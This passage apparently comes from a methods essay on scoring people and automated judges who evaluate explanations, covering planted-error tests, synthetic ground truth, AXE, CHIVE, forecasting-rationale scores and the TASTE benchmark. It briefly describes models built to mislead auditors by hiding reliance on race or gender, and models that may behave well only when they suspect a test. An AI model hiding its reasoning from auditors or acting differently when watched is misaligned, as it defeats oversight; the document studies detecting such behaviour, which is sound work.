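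In the training experiment, three of the four copies were trying to answer honestly. The theorems also cover a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion for further research. They prove that, when everyone starts from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium scores higher. This improves on the game with Anna, Bob and Charlie, where lazy agreement scored as well as hard work. If every evaluator calls every explanation "sound", their reports are perfectly predictable from the start, so each evaluator scores ln(1/1) = 0.

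But the proof assumes that participants have only their own private answer to report or distort. Evaluators of explanations can also see how long each one is. Suppose half the explanations are sound, and honest evaluators judge each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two of them agree 68% of the time, and the formula gives each an average score of about 0.07. If they instead call the longer half of the explanations "sound" and the rest "unsound", they always agree, and each scores ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, about ten times as much. If quality is unrelated to length, an evaluator who goes back to judging quality while the others rate by length will score zero on average. An organiser who looks only at the scores will prefer the panel that rates by length, but including a few long explanations already known to be bad would reveal the problem.

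## Scoring evaluators on cases with known answers

An organiser who knows the quality of even a few explanations can detect a panel that rates by length. In the earlier example of four evaluators, A, B and C followed length and D judged well, but the organiser could not tell this from the ratings alone. Suppose the organiser knows that the 250-word explanation deserves a 1 and the 80-word one a 5. A rated them 5 and 2, so A was off by 4 points and 3 points, while D rated them 2 and 5 and was off by 1 point and 0 points.

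An organiser can score evaluators by mixing known-answer cases in with ordinary explanations, without saying which they are, and comparing each evaluator's verdicts with the answers. Getting the answers is difficult. Some come from resolved forecasts, which researchers can also use to build automated scores. Organisers can also build a system whose workings they control, damage a sound explanation on purpose, or check whether an explanation helps its reader predict something new. These methods test different skills, so an evaluator may do well on one and badly on another.

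### Building the system

The odd heatmap for a bird classifier was ambiguous because nobody knew which parts of the picture the classifier used. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, remove the ambiguity by working with artificial birds. They start from FunnyBirds, an existing collection of computer-drawn birds, each with a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body. Particular combinations of parts define 50 invented species, and a model learns to tell the species apart from the pictures alone. To find out how much a part matters to the model, researchers redraw the same bird without it and see how far the model's output f falls:

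importance of a part = f(picture) − f(picture without the part)

For example, if the model is 90% confident of a species when the bird has wings and 30% confident when it doesn't, the wings have an importance of 0.6.

Cutting the wings out of a photograph would be unreliable, because it leaves a hole unlike anything in the training data and the model may react to the hole. In FunnyBirds, the gap can be filled with the background behind the wings, and the training pictures include birds with missing parts. The resulting answer describes the model rather than the species, so if beaks help to define a species but the model has learned to ignore them, the correct explanation gives the beak no importance.

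Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to silhouettes, to time series they made by tracing a silhouette's outline, and to tables with three numerical features. They compared the output of nine explanation methods with the true importances, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. On silhouettes, the best methods scored 0.38. On time series, the best score was 0.52, and a version of SHAP scored 0.007. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98. The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest match on silhouettes but was the best at separating important regions from unimportant ones, a task on which the gradient did no better than chance.

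The gradient's 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because the correct answers for tables were almost gradients themselves. The researchers defined a feature's importance as the change in the model's output when the feature falls by one hundredth of its range. If they had defined it by comparing each feature with its average value, another method might have scored highest. A built case therefore has a known answer only to a specific question, and an organiser has to tell evaluators what that question is.

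The study scored explanation methods, but an organiser could score evaluators by showing them several explanations of the same bird and asking which is right. Evaluators who see just a bird and a heatmap can judge only plausibility, so a fair test would also let them try the model on other pictures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that artificial data may lack the complexity of real applications, and recommend tests on such data to complement evaluation on real data.

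### Planting errors

An organiser can test evaluators by taking a good written argument and putting flaws into it. Researchers did this with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, by adding nine major errors to each of three reports of clinical trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* puts the number of reviewers at 607. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 of them examined each paper and that they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, or about a third at best. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another experiment, which used an invented paper whose results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice. This is worrying for anyone who relies on experts to judge explanations, since their main task is to check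 whether the reasons support the conclusion.

Organisers need papers that evaluators have not seen before. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a study of trainee doctors, used articles published between 2004 and 2007, which the trainees were unlikely to have read. It added ten errors to each article by breaking the reporting guidelines for that type of research.

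Language models can now plant errors in large numbers. In *FLAWS* (2025), a model picks one of a paper's claims and changes a passage so that the claim no longer holds. One paper claimed that reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's work could obtain up to 30% of their group's papers without detection, and the model targeted the formula for matching reviewers to papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses a collection closer to ordinary explanations. Each of its 115 papers comes in an original version and three versions with one logical error each, such as a conclusion that no longer fits its result or a finding that goes beyond the evidence.

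It is hard to plant errors that are difficult enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Making it harder required deleting text as well as altering it, because a missing sentence leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors and classed 33 as real errors, two as not errors and five as ambiguous. A perfect evaluator could therefore score as low as 82.5% on those cases, and would receive feedback about mistakes they had not made.

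An evaluator who calls everything flawed will find every planted error, so a test also needs sound cases. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses one clean copy of each paper and three damaged ones. Each damaged copy normally has four errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, with one each in the mathematics, the numbers, the citations and the general content. Spreading the errors over three copies keeps each copy closer to a real paper. But a clean copy may still contain mistakes from the original paper, and an evaluator who finds one will seem to have raised a false alarm. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also acknowledges that its planted errors may not reflect the natural mix of errors.

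Organisers can avoid some of these problems by checking only whether a rating changes as it should. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests language models acting as judges. The tool edits the text under evaluation, or the judge's instructions, and specifies in advance whether the verdict should stay the same or move in a particular direction, so nobody has to know the correct rating. The same method works for people. For example, deleting the only evidence for a conclusion should lower a rating, and repeating the summary should not raise it. Reviewers in the NeurIPS padding experiment failed a test of this type.

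Such tests allow specific feedback, such as "people on your panel gave half a point more when we repeated the summary". Individual feedback is harder to give, because an evaluator who reads both versions close together will notice the edit. The organiser has to leave a long gap between the two readings or compare groups, as the NeurIPS researchers did.

Planted errors mainly test whether evaluators notice faults. An evaluator who is excellent at finding wrong numbers may still be poor at judging which of two sound explanations is more important or more likely to be true.

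### References that people write

Researchers in language processing have mostly used a simpler source of answers. They ask people to write or mark the correct explanation in advance, then score a system's explanation by how much it overlaps with that reference. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) examines this practice using HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Systems answer each question and list the sentences that support the answer. In one example, a system had to give the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. It answered correctly but listed an irrelevant sentence about the size of Ghanzi and left out the sentence that gives the desert's area. It got half marks because it had found one of the two marked sentences.

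Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as a system that gave correct answers supported by random sentences. The ratings included how much an explanation helped the workers decide whether the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below .5. The score that determined the official ranking also correlated less well with human ratings among systems submitted later, and some of its correlations became negative. Schuff and colleagues see this decline as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. That is plausible, but a trend across only ten real systems is weak evidence.

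The human ratings were not ground truth either, so they don't prove that the automatic scores were wrong. Schuff and colleagues asked people about perceived quality and assumed that the explanations were faithful. They also cite an experiment in which people rated one decision aid as more helpful but performed better with another. The marked sentences have a similar weakness, because they show what supports the correct answer, not what the system used to reach it.

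The study shows that two substitutes for the truth disagree, so an organiser cannot assume that a system that does well on one will do well on the other. It does not show which substitute is better. The workers' ratings of whether the answers were correct correlated closely with the automatic scores for answers, so the workers do not seem to have been careless, and the disagreement was specific to explanations.

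### Predicting the model's output

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to reference explanations for another reason. Researchers often use the same reference for every case, or for every model. Suppose a model adds two inputs with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reference is those weights. Common scores depend only on whether an explanation has the inputs in the right order and with the right signs, so any explanation that ranks the first input above the second and makes both positive gets full marks. The same explanation would also get full marks for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, which almost ignores the second input, and for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, which uses both about equally. As Rawal and colleagues later emphasised, this hides the differences between models that predict alike but work differently.

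They propose three principles for any method of scoring feature importances:

- Local contextualization: the best explanation should be able to differ from one case to another.
- Model relativism: it should be able to differ from one model to another.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model treats artificial inputs that are unlike real data.

The first two principles rule out a fixed reference, but not all known answers. The bird pictures satisfy both principles because researchers calculate the importances separately for each picture and each model.

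The third principle is aimed at sensitivity tests, the usual alternative to a reference. One such test, PGI, changes the inputs that an explanation calls important and measures how far the model's output moves. Another, PGU, changes the supposedly unimportant inputs, which should have little effect. Rawal and colleagues argue that these tests are circular. LIME produces its explanations by changing inputs at random and fitting a simple model to the results, so a test that changes inputs in a similar way will favour LIME whether or not its explanations are right. They show that for every test in a broad class, some explanation method gets the best possible score by construction. Researchers are still developing sensitivity tests. Singh, Barsky and colleagues propose one in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) that penalizes heatmaps for covering more of a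 picture than necessary. They defend it partly by its fit with human intuition, which brings back the problem of plausibility.

Rawal and colleagues' own method, AXE, uses the model's predictions on real data as the known answers. If an explanation has found the features that matter, those features alone should be enough to guess what the model will predict. For a set of cases and their explanations, AXE works as follows:

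1. Take one case and pick the n features that its explanation ranks as most important, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
2. Ignore all other features and find the k cases in the data that are most similar on those n.
3. Look up what the model predicted for these neighbours, and use that to guess its prediction for the original case.
4. Check the guess against the model's actual prediction.
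5. Repeat for every case. The score is the share of correct guesses.

Suppose the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs "yes" whenever the first feature is above zero. One explanation attributes the "yes" at (2, 2) to the first feature, and another attributes it to the second. Cases with a first feature near 2 come from the two right-hand clusters, where the model always outputs "yes", so the correct explanation scores about 1. Cases with a second feature near 2 come from the two upper clusters, where the model outputs "yes" half the time, so the incorrect explanation scores about 0.5.

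PGI also has trouble with this example, because small changes to either feature leave the output at "yes" and both explanations score zero. Telling them apart requires changing the first feature by more than 2, which often produces points between the clusters, where there are no real data.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on ten models that can mislead an auditor. Each based its predictions on race or gender but caused LIME or SHAP to attribute them to a harmless feature. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the misleading ones for all ten models. PGI failed on three and PGU on seven. This is good evidence against the sensitivity tests, but the task was fairly easy for AXE because each model relied on a single feature.

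AXE also scored the four conflicting explanations of one patient's diabetes classification, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP got 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and Gradients 0.4. With five neighbours, the difference between first and second place is a single patient. Since AXE ignores signs, it cannot show whether the patient's BMI counted for or against diabetes, one of the main points of disagreement.

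AXE can also give a high score to an explanation that names a feature the model never used. If a model's decisions depend on income, and people in the same postcode have similar incomes, postcode will predict those decisions well. An organiser who scores evaluators against AXE is therefore testing whether they can recognise predictive features, which is useful but not quite the same as recognising faithful explanations. AXE also covers only feature importances for tabular data.

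### Running the experiment

An organiser can separate causes from mere predictors by changing a suspected cause and checking whether the outcome changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this for the behaviour of language models in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. In one case, the model Gemma had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have caused the error, in which case renaming them should remove it. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only one with the names "a" and "b".

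Their system, CHIVE, finds such cases automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second language model looks for unexpected behaviour and investigates it by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, and collecting 30 new responses after each edit. Another model then checks whether the experiments support the resulting explanation.

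Karvonen and colleagues use the results of individual experiments as the known answers, not these explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item describes an edit and claims that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the actual change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out anything in between. They also remove claims with vague causes, results they cannot reproduce and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 claims.

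They used the claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. Activation oracles answer questions about it, natural-language autoencoders describe it in sentences, and sparse autoencoders break it down into labelled features. An AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without a tool or with up to five uses of one. The table shows the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

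| Information available to the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The same was true for a second target model and for agents from two other companies. One of those agents did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder (0.654, down from 0.793). The tools changed between 8% and 16% of the first agent's answers, so the agents did not simply ignore them. But the tools' outputs mostly described the edited feature and the behaviour without stating that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims in one sample.

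Prediction tests can also catch explanations that are convincing but wrong. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models to use in predicting the results of experiments. The explanations improved the predictions of weaker models but made the strongest models less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often mistaken. An explanation's score therefore depends partly on which model reads it. To score an evaluator with such a test, an organiser could use the same models as readers for every explanation, measure how much each explanation improves their predictions, and check whether the evaluator rated the more helpful ones higher.

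### How many cases a score needs

*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts to measure how accurately they identify problems. This takes more manuscripts than an organiser might expect. Suppose an evaluator judges 20 known cases as sound or unsound and gets 15 right. The score is 75%, but with another 20 cases it might have been quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, is

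(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 20, it runs from 53% to 89%. The evaluator could be barely better than a coin or could be very good. A colleague who gets 12 right has an interval from 39% to 78%, so the test gives little reason to rank one above the other.

The problem is worse when an organiser compares many people. If 20 evaluators each judge 20 cases, and all of them would be right 75% of the time in the long run, the best will typically get about 18 right and the worst about 11. That gap is due to luck, so it gives the organiser no good reason to promote the first and drop the last.

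With 200 cases, a score of 75% has a confidence interval from 69% to 80%. An organiser needs about 290 cases per evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two evaluators whose true accuracies are 80% and 70%. At ten minutes a case, that is about 48 hours of work for each evaluator. Producing the cases may be cheaper than having people judge them, since CHIVE's investigations cost about $2 each in model fees.

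A score on part of a test is less precise than a score on the whole test. If 10 of the 20 cases are flawed and an evaluator catches 8 of them, the interval for the share of flawed cases it catches runs from 49% to 94%.

A short test can reveal a large bias, but it is less useful for detecting small differences between evaluators. An evaluator who is right 75% of the time has about a one in a million chance of getting ten independent cases all wrong. If someone approves ten padded explanations that the organiser knows to be bad, the organiser can tell them with some confidence that they overrate such explanations.

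### Whether the skill carries over

Even a long test measures skill only on cases that someone could check, and those cases may be unusual. Planted errors are often confined to a sentence or two, built systems are simple, and Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours with clear causes for their main test. An evaluator could do well on all of these cases and still judge explanations poorly when nobody can check them.

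Some evidence supports this objection. The tools that failed to help with natural behaviour had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked investigators to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that artificial quirks are easier to find because they show up as content unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. Planted errors in an argument might stand out from the surrounding text in a similar way. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method for making models' stated reasoning more faithful, which gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt but only 2 points on a more general set of questions.

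Other results are more encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small model to predict the outcomes of their experiments, then asked it whether removing a planted hint would change its answer, a type of question it had not trained on. Before training, it predicted a change almost every time. After training, on questions about moral judgements, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so false alarms were still common. The skill transferred well to one new setting but only partly to another, and both had known answers.

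Karvonen and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that there is no better option. They accept that predicting their experiments has no value in itself, because anyone with access to the model could run them. People most need explanations when no experiment can settle a question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but did not say so. By definition, nobody can score an explanation of such a case. They therefore propose a proxy made up of checkable questions of the same form, in which a model does something unusual and someone has to say why. Success on the proxy gives some reason for trust, and failure is a bad sign for harder cases. They add that the proxy is only as good as the overlap between the causes it can check and the causes people want to know about.

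Failing a test on cases with known answers is stronger evidence about an evaluator than passing one. An evaluator who cannot tell which explanations are right when the causes are clear is unlikely to do better when the causes are obscure, while one who passes may be relying on clues that only checkable cases contain. Even failure is not conclusive, because a person or tool may be good at a different task from the one tested.

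Organisers can partly test the objection by scoring the same evaluators on different types of known cases, such as planted errors, experiments on language models and resolved forecasts. If the best evaluators on one type are also the best on the others, it is more reasonable to expect them to be the best on cases that nobody can check. If the correlation between scores falls as the cases become less alike, organisers learn how far they can trust a score.

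Such a study would need long tests. Suppose evaluators' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points around an average of 75%. Even if their skill carried over perfectly, their scores on two 20-case tests would correlate at only about .41, because so much of each score is luck. With 200 cases per test, the correlation would be about .88. A weak correlation between two short tests would therefore provide little evidence about whether the skill carries over.

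As a more direct test, an organiser can keep evaluators' ratings of explanations that nobody can check today, and score those ratings if better instruments or later events supply the answers. The organiser can then see whether the evaluators' scores on known cases at the time of rating predicted how accurate these ratings were.

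## Automated judges and scores learned from outcomes

Resolved forecasts are the most plentiful known-answer cases, because one tournament can produce tens of thousands of rationales and a record of what happened. Although a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of its rationale, researchers can use thousands of outcomes to find which kinds of reasoning go with accurate forecasts, then score new rationales automatically. Karvetski and colleagues built their Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs) this way. Most explanations have no outcomes to learn from, so developers of automated judges (language models used as evaluators) often try to reproduce experts' verdicts instead.

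### How the EQM score works

The method has four steps:

1. Define the patterns. The researchers described sixty reasoning patterns in plain English and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. "Statistical Reasoning", for example, means using past cases or data to inform the forecast, and "Simplification Bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simple view.
2. Score the text. GPT-4o receives the question, the date, the forecaster's probability and the rationale, along with all sixty descriptions. It gives each pattern a 0 for no evidence, a 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or a 2 for clear evidence.
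3. Score the forecast. The researchers calculate how far its Brier score beat the crowd's.
4. Learn the weights. A type of regression called LASSO finds a weighted sum of the pattern scores that predicts the number from step 3. This sum is the rationale's EQM score.

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. With dozens of overlapping patterns, it would give some weight to nearly all of them, including patterns that matched accuracy only by coincidence. LASSO adds a penalty for the total size of the weights:

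minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the accuracy of forecast i, xᵢⱼ is its score on pattern j, bⱼ is the pattern's weight, b₀ is a constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest case, where the patterns are unrelated and share a scale, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.02, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.03, and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0, which removes the pattern. Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten patterns that rarely varied, and LASSO kept 19 of the other 50 for predicting the accuracy of single forecasts.

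The rationale for the 2% forecast on North Korea shows how this works. The forecaster wrote that time was running out and that Kim had not shown any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. Suppose GPT-4o gives a 2 for "Forecast and Rationale Align", since these reasons fit a forecast of 2%. It gives a 1 for "Extreme Confidence", a 1 for "Confirmation Bias", because the forecaster mentions only evidence against the talks, and a 0 for "Inevitable or Impossible". These four patterns have the two largest positive and two largest negative weights. Applying the weights directly to the scores, for simplicity, gives

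(2 × 0.023) + (0 × 0.011) − (1 × 0.019) − (1 × 0.010) = 0.017

The full calculation adds the other 15 patterns and the constant. If the forecaster had said flatly that the talks would not resume, "Extreme Confidence" might have scored 2, and the sum would have fallen to −0.002.

The other forecaster in that example also answered 2%, and so has the same Brier score, but argued from precedent. GPT-4o would probably score that rationale higher on "Statistical Reasoning" and lower on "Inside View", which means ignoring past cases and counts against forecasters in the whole-season version of the EQM score. The two rationales can therefore get different EQM scores. These scores are predictions based on how similar rationales fared on other questions, so they do not prove that one forecaster reasoned better about North Korea.

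The weights are also a poor guide to writing. "Inevitable or Impossible" has a positive weight and "Extreme Confidence" a negative one, although their names suggest similar habits. When patterns overlap, a weight reflects only what its pattern adds after the regression has accounted for the others.

### Single forecasts and whole seasons

Karvetski and colleagues tested the score on 55,463 rationales from the IARPA tournament, each at least ten words long and attached to a yes-or-no question. They compared it with older text-analysis methods, which produced 122 features, such as how often a text uses certain categories of words. They fitted both sets of features in the same way and tested them on held-out data.

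| Correlation with | EQM score | Older text analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single forecast | .19 | .06 |
| Accuracy of a forecaster over a season | .51 | .39 |

The researchers had also registered their predictions about individual patterns in advance. Of the 23 patterns that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 did so in the predicted direction, as did 34 of the 36 that clearly correlated with the accuracy of forecasters.

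A correlation of .19 leaves more than 96% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, but much of that variation is luck. If an event has a true chance q of happening and a forecaster says p, the average Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecaster's error, which is smallest when the forecaster reports the true chance. The second part is luck, which nobody can avoid. In the earlier example of an event with a 10% chance, the careless forecaster's average of 0.13 is 0.04 error and 0.09 luck, while the careful forecaster's 0.09 is all luck.

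On a single question, the careful forecaster's advantage averages 0.04, which is small compared with its standard deviation of 0.12. Over 36 independent questions of this kind, the average advantage is still expected to be 0.04, but its standard deviation is only 0.02. Accuracy over a season therefore measures skill much better than accuracy on one forecast, and any sensible indicator of skill will correlate more strongly with season accuracy.

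The season figure is also higher because each forecaster's EQM score draws on at least ten rationales, so one hasty text or one mistake by GPT-4o matters less. In addition, the season measure rewards people who update their forecasts, while the measure for single forecasts uses only each person's first answer. People who write careful rationales may also update more often. The .51 is therefore a reason to use EQMs when choosing forecasters, but it overstates how useful EQMs are for choosing between two rationales.

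### Why it finds weak reasoning more easily

When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by EQM score, average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third. It rose by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. For forecasters, the gains within the lowest, middle and top three groups were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08 on a different scale, so the score was still useful among the better forecasters.

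A likely reason is that the heavily weighted patterns mostly identify faults. Nearly every rationale scores above zero on "Forecast and Rationale Align", so this pattern can lower the scores of the few that contradict their own forecasts but does little to distinguish the rest. A rationale with no confirmation bias or extreme confidence may be either competent or excellent. An excellent one could stand out because of a piece of local knowledge or a well-chosen comparison, but general patterns such as "Fact Based" score an ordinary fact much the same as a decisive one.

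This limits how much the score can improve a group forecast. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty with the best scores. Choosing forecasts by the EQM score of each rationale did little to improve the group's median, which most extreme forecasts barely affect anyway. Choosing people by past accuracy, or by their EQM scores averaged over many rationales, helped more.

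### Comparison with a track record

In a second study, Karvetski and colleagues followed forecasters from one season to the next to compare EQMs with other predictors of accuracy. The table shows correlations averaged over three pairs of seasons. For update size, it shows the absolute value, because forecasters who made smaller updates tended to be more accurate.

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
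|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Average size of updates | .13 | .57 |
| EQM score | .16 | .55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Older text analysis | .05 | .43 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

Past accuracy best predicts how well forecasters will do because forecasting skill is fairly stable, and last season's results reflect everything a person does well, including what they never write down. Part of the .70 may also reflect how consistently people participate. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy in both seasons by the share of questions they had answered, and people who answer most questions one year probably do so the next.

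The EQM score may have done slightly better than past accuracy on single forecasts because it can change from one rationale to the next, while past accuracy is the same number for everything a person writes in a season. The score also needs no track record, so an organiser can use it on a newcomer's first rationale.

### New questions and remaining limits

GPT-4o's training data included text written after the tournament ended, so it may have included the fact that the six-party talks did not resume. Since the model also received each forecaster's probability, it could have given higher scores to rationales whose forecasts had turned out to be right. The *Team Dynamics* experiment avoids this problem because its questions resolved well after the model's training data ended in October 2023. In that experiment, the EQM score's correlations were .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters,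 close enough to the original .19 and .51 to rule out memorized outcomes as the main explanation.

Seeing the probability also gave GPT-4o an advantage over the tournament's human raters, who saw only the text and so could not judge whether a rationale fit its forecast.

The results are correlational. Careful people may both write factual rationales and make good forecasts, in which case adding facts to a careless person's rationale would not improve the forecast. Karvetski and colleagues found that a randomly assigned course in probability raised scores for "Statistical Reasoning", "Fact Based" and "Best Practices". This shows that training can change the patterns, but not that changing them makes forecasts more accurate. People who write rationales and know the patterns could imitate them to raise their scores.

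The score also measures only what the forecaster wrote. Someone who chose 2% by instinct and added a precedent afterwards can score as well as someone who started from the precedent. No step checks whether the facts are true, so an invented precedent could raise a score. All the data come from forecasting, so there is no evidence yet that the same patterns predict quality in accounts of an AI model's behaviour or in research proposals.

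The scoring was fairly stable across the two language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa of .59 and predicted accuracy about as well. But when the researchers had GPT-4o score each pattern in a separate request instead of all sixty together, only about 60% of the scores stayed the same. An organiser who shortens the list should therefore check the scores and refit the weights.

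### Judges that reproduce experts' labels

Karvetski and colleagues also used LASSO to predict the human ratings instead of accuracy, from the same patterns and the length of the text. The resulting score correlated at .74 with the tournament ratings and at .54 with the ratings in *Team Dynamics*, which came from different people following different instructions. This is a good result by the usual test of an automated judge, agreement with people, but the tournament ratings themselves correlated at only .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

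Nobody can calculate that last figure without outcomes. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a careful method, developed at the organisation Forum AI, for building judges for such cases. They first interview senior experts from a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds. The experts evaluate the same AI-written responses and explain what they noticed and how a change in the response would alter their verdict. A small group then turns the interviews into written standards, each with a rating scale and space for reasons.

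A largely separate group of experts then applies the standards to a set of responses. If they disagree about an item, a senior expert decides. If they keep disagreeing about a standard, the developers rewrite it. If the disagreement is a reasonable difference of opinion, it goes to a larger group and, if necessary, to a majority vote. The developers then adjust an automated judge to match the resulting "gold" labels until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving. They no longer change the standards at this stage, because they could then redefine quality as whatever the judge could detect.

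Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI-written news reporting. They measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On two measures of source quality, alpha was .83 and .69. They measured the judge with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, with recall R, the share of true positives that it finds:

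F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The judge's F1 scores were .81 and .97. On neutrality, alpha was .72 and F1 was .86.

F1 does not correct for chance, so the .97 is hard to interpret. If 94 of 100 sources were acceptable, a judge that approved all 100 without reading any would have a precision of .94, a recall of 1 and an F1 of .97. The comparison with ordinary language models is better evidence. The calibrated judges did better on every measure of source quality, so writing down how experts reason seems to help a model match them.

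It is less clear that automated judges should match the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues base their case partly on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Doctors and financial analysts may meet both conditions in parts of their work, but people who evaluate explanations seldom find out whether they were right. By this standard, their intuitions need checking before anyone automates them. Training a judge on the majority votes is also a problem, because it learns one side of a reasonable disagreement as the correct answer.

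### TASTE

Outcomes are especially hard to obtain in AI safety research, because much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether language models can predict which research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

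At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, researchers who reported strong confidence in their revised scores agreed with researchers from the other discussion pair 68% of the time, but agreement was only 49% when Baig and colleagues included every level of confidence. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgements were sound more than it improved their judgement in general, though the 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

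Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements in the recorded discussions to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text, and 9% to one researcher not knowing about earlier work. An organiser could reduce these with better texts and more reading time. But they attributed 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

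The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and that researcher's preference was treated as the correct answer. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

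With only 92 pairs, 60% is weak evidence of skill. If all 19 tested models had guessed once on every pair, the best would typically have got about 60% right. Averaging each model's score over four runs reduces the effect of luck, but many pairs share a proposal, which increases it. Better evidence of Fable 5's skill is that its score rose from 48% to 60% with more computation for reasoning, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

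Every other model scored within two standard deviations of chance, including the one at 41%. Its below-chance score could be bad luck on so small a test. If the score stayed below chance on more pairs, it would mean that the model could detect something the researchers cared about but ranked proposals the opposite way, which is a different problem from being unable to tell them apart.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' poor results. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals for answering the original question, despite instructions not to focus on it. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs whose proposals shared a question, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers.

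A reader of the *TASTE* post on the discussion site LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal and four more to discuss it. They might agree more after a day's reading, and a model might do better if it could search for earlier work.

### What agreement with experts proves

How much a score of 60% reveals about a model's judgement depends on how often the experts are right. Suppose each pair does have a better proposal, the labels identify it with probability a, and a model identifies it with probability m. If their errors are independent,

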